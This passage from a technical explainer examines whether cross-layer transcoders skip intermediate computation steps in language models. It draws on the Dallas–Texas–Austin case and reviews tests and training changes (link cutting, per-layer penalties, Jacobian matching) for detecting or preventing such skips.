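The PLTs would have made the opposite mistake on the licence, by replacing memory with a general rule. If anything, Olah's result casts more doubt on the CLT. The MIT licence appears almost word for word in many places, so training encourages a transcoder to memorise it even if Gemma did not. The CLT's account could therefore be wrong for reasons that have little to do with skipping layers. But the same is true of PLTs, so repetition alone doesn't explain why the two graphs differ.

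Shabalin and Piotrowski give a more general reason not to treat PLTs as ground truth. They compared how transcoders and the original MLPs respond to small changes in their input. In the PLTs they studied, most of the agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron. The other features agreed poorly with the MLP and varied more between training runs. A feature that exists only in a PLT may therefore be a product of that PLT's training run.

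Still, a PLT has less freedom to depart from the original model's method because, as Olah points out, each transcoder has to predict the result of a single step of the model. A CLT feature at layer 1, by contrast, may predict what an MLP twenty layers later will write. The original model can take many steps between those layers, and the CLT has to match only their results.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

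CLTs do not skip every step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the CLT's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote "Austin". So the CLT kept the intermediate step, Texas, even though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut that works alongside the two-step path.

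The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for "Austin", but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general. Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals in general, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

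In one test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, although features that did not represent US states sometimes had to be made stronger.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses what such a test can establish. The graph primarily explains the CLT, and the features that the researchers change also belong to the CLT, but the answer comes from Haiku. If the CLT misrepresented Haiku's computation, it would tend to predict effects that Haiku does not show. Lindsey and colleagues also regard the changes in Haiku's answers as their best evidence, because constrained patching, which they used, guarantees some of the effects on features.

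#### The same step without a CLT

Experiments on other models support the two-step account without relying on a CLT. *MicroLens* (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with a method that translates the residual stream at a given layer into words. Texas was among the top five words at the Dallas token from layer 6 onwards. It reached the last token at layer 23, and Austin appeared there only at layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at the Dallas token in layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento".

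*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced similar questions through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. It found neurons for Texas at layers 6 and 21, and neurons that promote "Austin" at layers 30 and 31. Llama is a different model from Haiku, but this result makes it more plausible that the Texas step in Haiku's graph is real.

#### Why this step survived

Lindsey and colleagues did not investigate why the CLT kept the step. One likely reason is that many questions can share Texas as an intermediate result. Suppose the training data links 30 Texan cities with 10 facts about the state. A table would need 300 features, one for each pair of city and fact. With a feature for Texas in the middle, 30 features for the cities, one for the state and 10 for the facts would be enough, or 41 in total. When the number of features is limited, training should favor the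 smaller set. In the toy model, by contrast, the table was small enough to fit easily.

The other reason is attention, which the toy model doesn't have. A CLT feature reads the stream at one token and writes to MLP outputs at that same token, so steps that all take place at a single token are easier to skip. In Gemma 3 4B, Texas appears first at the Dallas token and reaches the last token many layers later. A feature at the last token can't use this information until attention moves it there, however many layers the feature can write to. If Haiku works similarly, a feature at the Dallas token couldn't replace the MLPs' computation at the last token, where the answer forms.

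Attention doesn't completely prevent a CLT from skipping steps. It may bring information about Dallas as well as Texas to the last token, where a CLT feature could learn to detect Dallas and promote "Austin" directly. In the graph, this would look just like a shortcut in the original model, so Haiku's direct path may be partly real and partly an effect of the CLT. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier research on other models that also found two-step recall to be only part of the explanation, so at least some of the shortcut is probably real.

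#### How typical is the Dallas example?

The example shows that a CLT can keep an intermediate step, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. A skipped step is also hard to notice because it may not produce an error node.

In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, for example, the researchers found that features for possible rhyme words were active before Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, which suggests that it planned the ending in advance. For the other poems, they could not tell whether Haiku didn't plan the ending or the CLT lacked features for the planned words.

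Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, counted how often an intermediate step appears in PLT graphs. They made graphs of Gemma 2 2B for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. A language model sorted the features into groups by meaning, and in 97 graphs it found a group for the right state or country. In two of the other three, a person found suitable features that the language model had overlooked. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Patel and colleagues did not repeat the count with a CLT, which would have shown how often the state or country disappears when features can write across layers.

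## How can skipped steps be detected or prevented?

A CLT can skip a step and still reconstruct every output, so its reconstruction error doesn't reveal the skip. Researchers have to compare the CLT with something else, such as a set of PLTs or the original model's response to an intervention. Lange and colleagues suggest several such tests in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, and changes that might stop CLTs from skipping steps.

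### Active features at each layer

The test that takes the least compute compares the number of active features at each layer of a CLT and of matching PLTs, as Lange and colleagues did on GPT-2. Fewer active features in the CLT's late layers than in the PLTs' suggest that early features produce part of those layers' output, but the counts don't show whether that part is a repeated signal or a new calculation.

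Comparing PLT features across layers could help distinguish skipped steps from merged features. Suppose the PLTs have 14 active features at a late layer and the CLT has 4. If the ten extra PLT features are near-copies of PLT features at earlier layers, the CLT has probably merged them. Any without an earlier counterpart are candidates for a skipped step. The strongest warning sign is a layer where the CLT has no active features although the original model's neurons are active, as in the toy model's second layer.

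### Neurons without a counterpart

A researcher can also set one neuron's activation to zero in the original model and see whether the output changes. If it does, the graph should contain something that represents that neuron. The toy model no longer writes the final result when its layer 1 neuron is set to zero, yet the CLT has no active feature at that layer.

This proves that layer 1 does necessary work, but not that the work is a separate step. If two layers each wrote half of the result directly from the inputs, removing the second layer's neuron would also damage the output, yet a CLT could still accurately represent both halves with one early feature.

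In real models, some neurons normally have no matching transcoder feature, even when the transcoder can't skip layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features whose weights closely match those of a single neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with about 32,000 features had a match for 78 percent of the neurons, and PLTs with about 256,000 features had one for 93 percent. Matches were much rarer in early layers. A neuron's lack of a match in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is therefore evidence of a skipped step mainly when a PLT does have a match for that neuron.

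Removing one unit at a time can also miss important ones. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features. If neurons are similarly redundant, removing one that takes part in an important step might not change the output.

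### Cutting the link between two layers

Lange and colleagues consider a third test the cleanest. The researcher hides an earlier layer's output from one later layer, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the later layer still produces its result.

In the toy model, when a and c are true and b and d are false, layer 0 writes e = 1 and g = 1, so layer 1 computes i = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. Setting e, f, g and h to zero in the input to layer 1 only gives the neuron an input of −1, so i becomes 0. The CLT's active features read only a, b, c and d, which have not changed, so the CLT wrongly predicts that i will still be 1. The PLTs' layer 1 features read e, f, g and h and correctly predict 0.

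Two hypothetical variants of the model help interpret the outcome. In one, each layer computes half of i directly from the four inputs. In the other, layer 0 writes half of i and layer 1 copies it.

| How the model produces i | Layer 1 writes, link intact | Layer 1 writes, link cut |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer computes half from the inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 copies what layer 0 wrote | 0.5 | 0 |
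| Layer 1 combines e, f, g and h | 1 | 0 |

If the result remains, the layers were contributing to it separately. If it disappears, the later layer depended on the earlier one but may only have amplified an existing signal. To tell amplification from a new step, the researcher also has to check whether the later layer writes in a new direction.

#### Why this is harder in a real model

Cutting the link is easy in the toy model because each value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, many features overlap. Hiding everything layer 10 wrote also removes many unrelated signals, while hiding only one signal requires knowing its direction. Researchers usually get that direction from a transcoder, which may itself be wrong.

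There are also many links to cut, since a model with 26 layers has 325 pairs of MLPs. Cutting the link from layer 10 to layer 20 still leaves indirect routes open, such as those through layer 15, attention and other tokens.

Deleting the hidden signal can mislead whether or not the result survives. The result may survive because the model has a second route to it, like the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin. It may disappear because the later MLP received an input unlike anything in its training, even if the result didn't depend on the signal. Replacing the signal is more informative. When researchers swap Texas for California and the model answers "Sacramento", general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

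Researchers could test for skipped steps without interventions by comparing the cross-layer transcoder with the original model on unusual text, where a transcoder that acts as a lookup table should fail. Failure would suggest skipped steps only if per-layer transcoders did better on the same text, since any transcoder becomes less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

Some models with known steps are closer to ordinary language models than toys are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network in which each MLP output is by construction the sum of a few vectors, one per active neuron, so researchers can check whether a transcoder finds those vectors. A single-layer transcoder's decoder vectors were, on average, 52.6 percent more similar to the true ones than a sparse autoencoder's. Training a CLT on such a network would show whether the CLT leaves out intermediate results when the inputs are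 more varied than 16 combinations of true and false.

### Charging separately for each layer

The repair that Lange and colleagues find most promising changes the sparsity penalty. At present, the penalty uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. They propose adding up the separate lengths instead:

$$\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d^{\,\ell}\|^2}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_\ell \|d^{\,\ell}\|.$$

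Before the tanh, writing to four layers would then cost as much as four separate features.

Lange and colleagues had not trained a CLT with this penalty when they proposed it. A commenter on their work had tried it on a small scale with Qwen 3 and seen little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Decoder lengths varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

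The tanh may also explain why so little changed. It levels off at 1 for each feature, so the new penalty removes the discount only for weak activations. In the next table, strength is again the activation multiplied by the constant $c$, and all decoder vectors have length 1.

| Strength | One feature, four layers: combined length | One feature, four layers: separate lengths | Four features, one layer each |
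|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.98 |

Applying the tanh to each layer's vector before adding would stop features that write to several layers from getting a lower penalty, whatever their strength. One feature writing to four layers would then always get the same penalty as four features that each write to one layer.

The drawback is that legitimate merging would no longer get a lower penalty either. A CLT's limited number of features would still favor merging repeated signals, but the overall pressure to merge would be weaker, and paths would probably get longer. The trade-off between accuracy and sparsity would probably also worsen, as it did for crosscoders.

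This repair doesn't work for CLTs that keep only the strongest features. The ranking that Zhuo and colleagues use already favours features with long decoders, and using the sum of the decoder lengths in that ranking would further favour features that write to many layers.

### Limiting how far a feature can write

Another proposal is to let each feature write to only a few layers. With 80 layers, a full CLT has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 decoder matrices. If each feature can write to at most five layers, including its own, the number falls to 390. With encoders included, the CLT would then have about 3 times as many weights as PLTs with the same number of features, instead of about 21 times.

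The limit also prevents the longest jumps, such as a first-layer feature writing the output of the last MLP, so the late layers would need features of their own. If all 80 layers repeat a signal, PLTs need 80 features to represent it and a full CLT needs one. A CLT with a range of five layers would need 16, so much of the shortening would remain.

But a feature can still skip any step that falls within its range. The toy model's two steps are in neighbouring layers, so even a range of two layers would allow the lookup table. In Gemma 3 4B, Texas reached the last token at layer 23 and Austin appeared there at layer 26, so a range of five layers would cover both. Only a range of one layer rules out skipping, and that turns the CLT back into a set of PLTs.

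Lange and colleagues expect that limiting the range of cross-layer decoders would prevent the worst cases, since many of the problems they saw involved long jumps, but they had not tested this. Lindsey and colleagues list a limited range among the open questions because it would save compute. They also suggest giving cross-layer decoders to only some features. That would reduce the number of weights, but the features that keep their decoders could still skip steps.

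### Requiring features at every layer

Training could also penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers. Lange and colleagues point out that this penalty might create meaningless features in layers that do little.

Fixing the same number of active features for every layer is an extreme version of this idea. In the one model where the effect is known, Qwen3-8B-Base, the replacement score was 0.04 lower than when training distributed the same total across layers. Fixing the number also may not restore the missing steps, because the additional late features could represent something else while early features still write the results.

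A more specific approach rewards features whose activations track those of actual neurons in the same layer. In the toy model, this would encourage a layer 1 feature that tracks the neuron for i. In a language model, single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so this approach could bring back the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a milder form in PLTs by starting each feature's encoder close to a neuron's input direction and then training as usual. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoders still resembled a neuron after training rose from 11 to 92 percent, with little loss of accuracy. A CLT could start in the same way, but its features could still learn to write to later layers.

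Their preliminary results for two public CLTs suggest the two aims conflict. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron at its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But a feature that correctly represents the shared work of several layers wouldn't need to match a single neuron in the first of them, so legitimate merging could produce the same pattern.

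### Matching a layer's derivatives

Other proposals compare how the transcoder and the model respond to small changes. Olah developed this idea for single-layer transcoders, which can also compute the right output in the wrong way. In his toy model, for example, the transcoder memorised a frequently occurring list of numbers instead of taking each number's absolute value.

A simplified case with three numbers shows the difference. Suppose the repeated list is (1, 1, 1) and the transcoder has learned the feature

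$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2),$$

which it writes to all three outputs. On the repeated list the feature equals 1, so every output is correct. If the first number rises to 1.1, the original gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

The Jacobian makes this visible without changing the input. It is the matrix of derivatives, which state how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated list, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. Olah added the squared difference between the two matrices to the training objective:

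$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

In the simplified case, the difference between the two Jacobians is 6, one for each of the six entries that differ. Calculating whole Jacobians would take far too much compute in a large model, so Olah multiplied both by the same random vector and compared the results, which measures the same difference on average. With the new term, the memorising feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three affected numbers stayed slightly distorted.

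Olah presents this result as preliminary and describes how a transcoder could get around some sparsity penalties. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have large derivatives while being barely active, so these penalties hardly count it. A tanh penalty reduces this advantage because it comes closer to counting the active features.

A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's may not be desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, the model's Jacobian contains one large effect for that feature and nine small ones for the others. Olah regards the small effects as a by-product that the transcoder should not have to copy.

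#### How well PLTs match

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an ordinary PLT and the MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The features that resemble single neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, and the remaining features reached about 0.05. Because a PLT can differ this much from the MLP, researchers still need to test a step in the original model if it appears only in the PLTs' graph.

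Sparsity limits the match because each active feature responds to changes along only one direction of the input. A transcoder with five active features can therefore respond to changes in at most five directions. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that the match also appeared to get worse as transcoders got larger.

One proposed alternative uses units that each apply a whole matrix to the residual stream when active, so a few units can respond to changes in many directions. At the same L0, its Jacobians were considerably closer to the original's, and the match was more stable as the replacement grew. But these units have no fixed output direction, so researchers need a separate set of features to build a graph, and the graphs are harder to use. Each replacement also covers only one layer, so it does not shorten paths by merging repeated signals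 across layers.

### Keeping short paths and missing steps

To apply derivative matching to a CLT, researchers have to choose which input to vary. Near the toy input used above, the original model computes i = (a − b − 1) + (c − d − 1) − 1, which is a − b + c − d − 3. The lookup feature computes the same expression, so it has the same derivatives with respect to a, b, c and d. Varying the input to the whole model would therefore not reveal the skipped step.

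Varying the input to layer 1 would reveal the skipped step, because the original neuron responds to e, f, g and h, while the CLT has no feature there to respond. However, penalizing this difference during training would also penalize the CLT in the variant where each layer computes half of i from the inputs. In that variant, the second layer reads a, b, c and d from its own input, while the CLT correctly uses one feature that reads them a layer earlier. The penalty would push the CLT towards a set of PLTs and lengthen its paths.

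A narrower penalty could compare only the responses to what earlier MLPs wrote, which would build the link-cutting test into training. It would leave shared work merged and restore the toy model's second step. But it would also split up amplification, because each amplifying layer responds to the one before it. Chains like the seven Copenhagen features would return, and merging such chains is one of the main ways a CLT shortens paths.

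To keep those chains merged, the penalty would have to exempt layers that only strengthen an existing signal. This is simple when the signal keeps the same direction, but features in the crosscoder experiments changed direction gradually across layers. Any threshold for a "new" direction would therefore leave some repeated signals split or some real steps merged.
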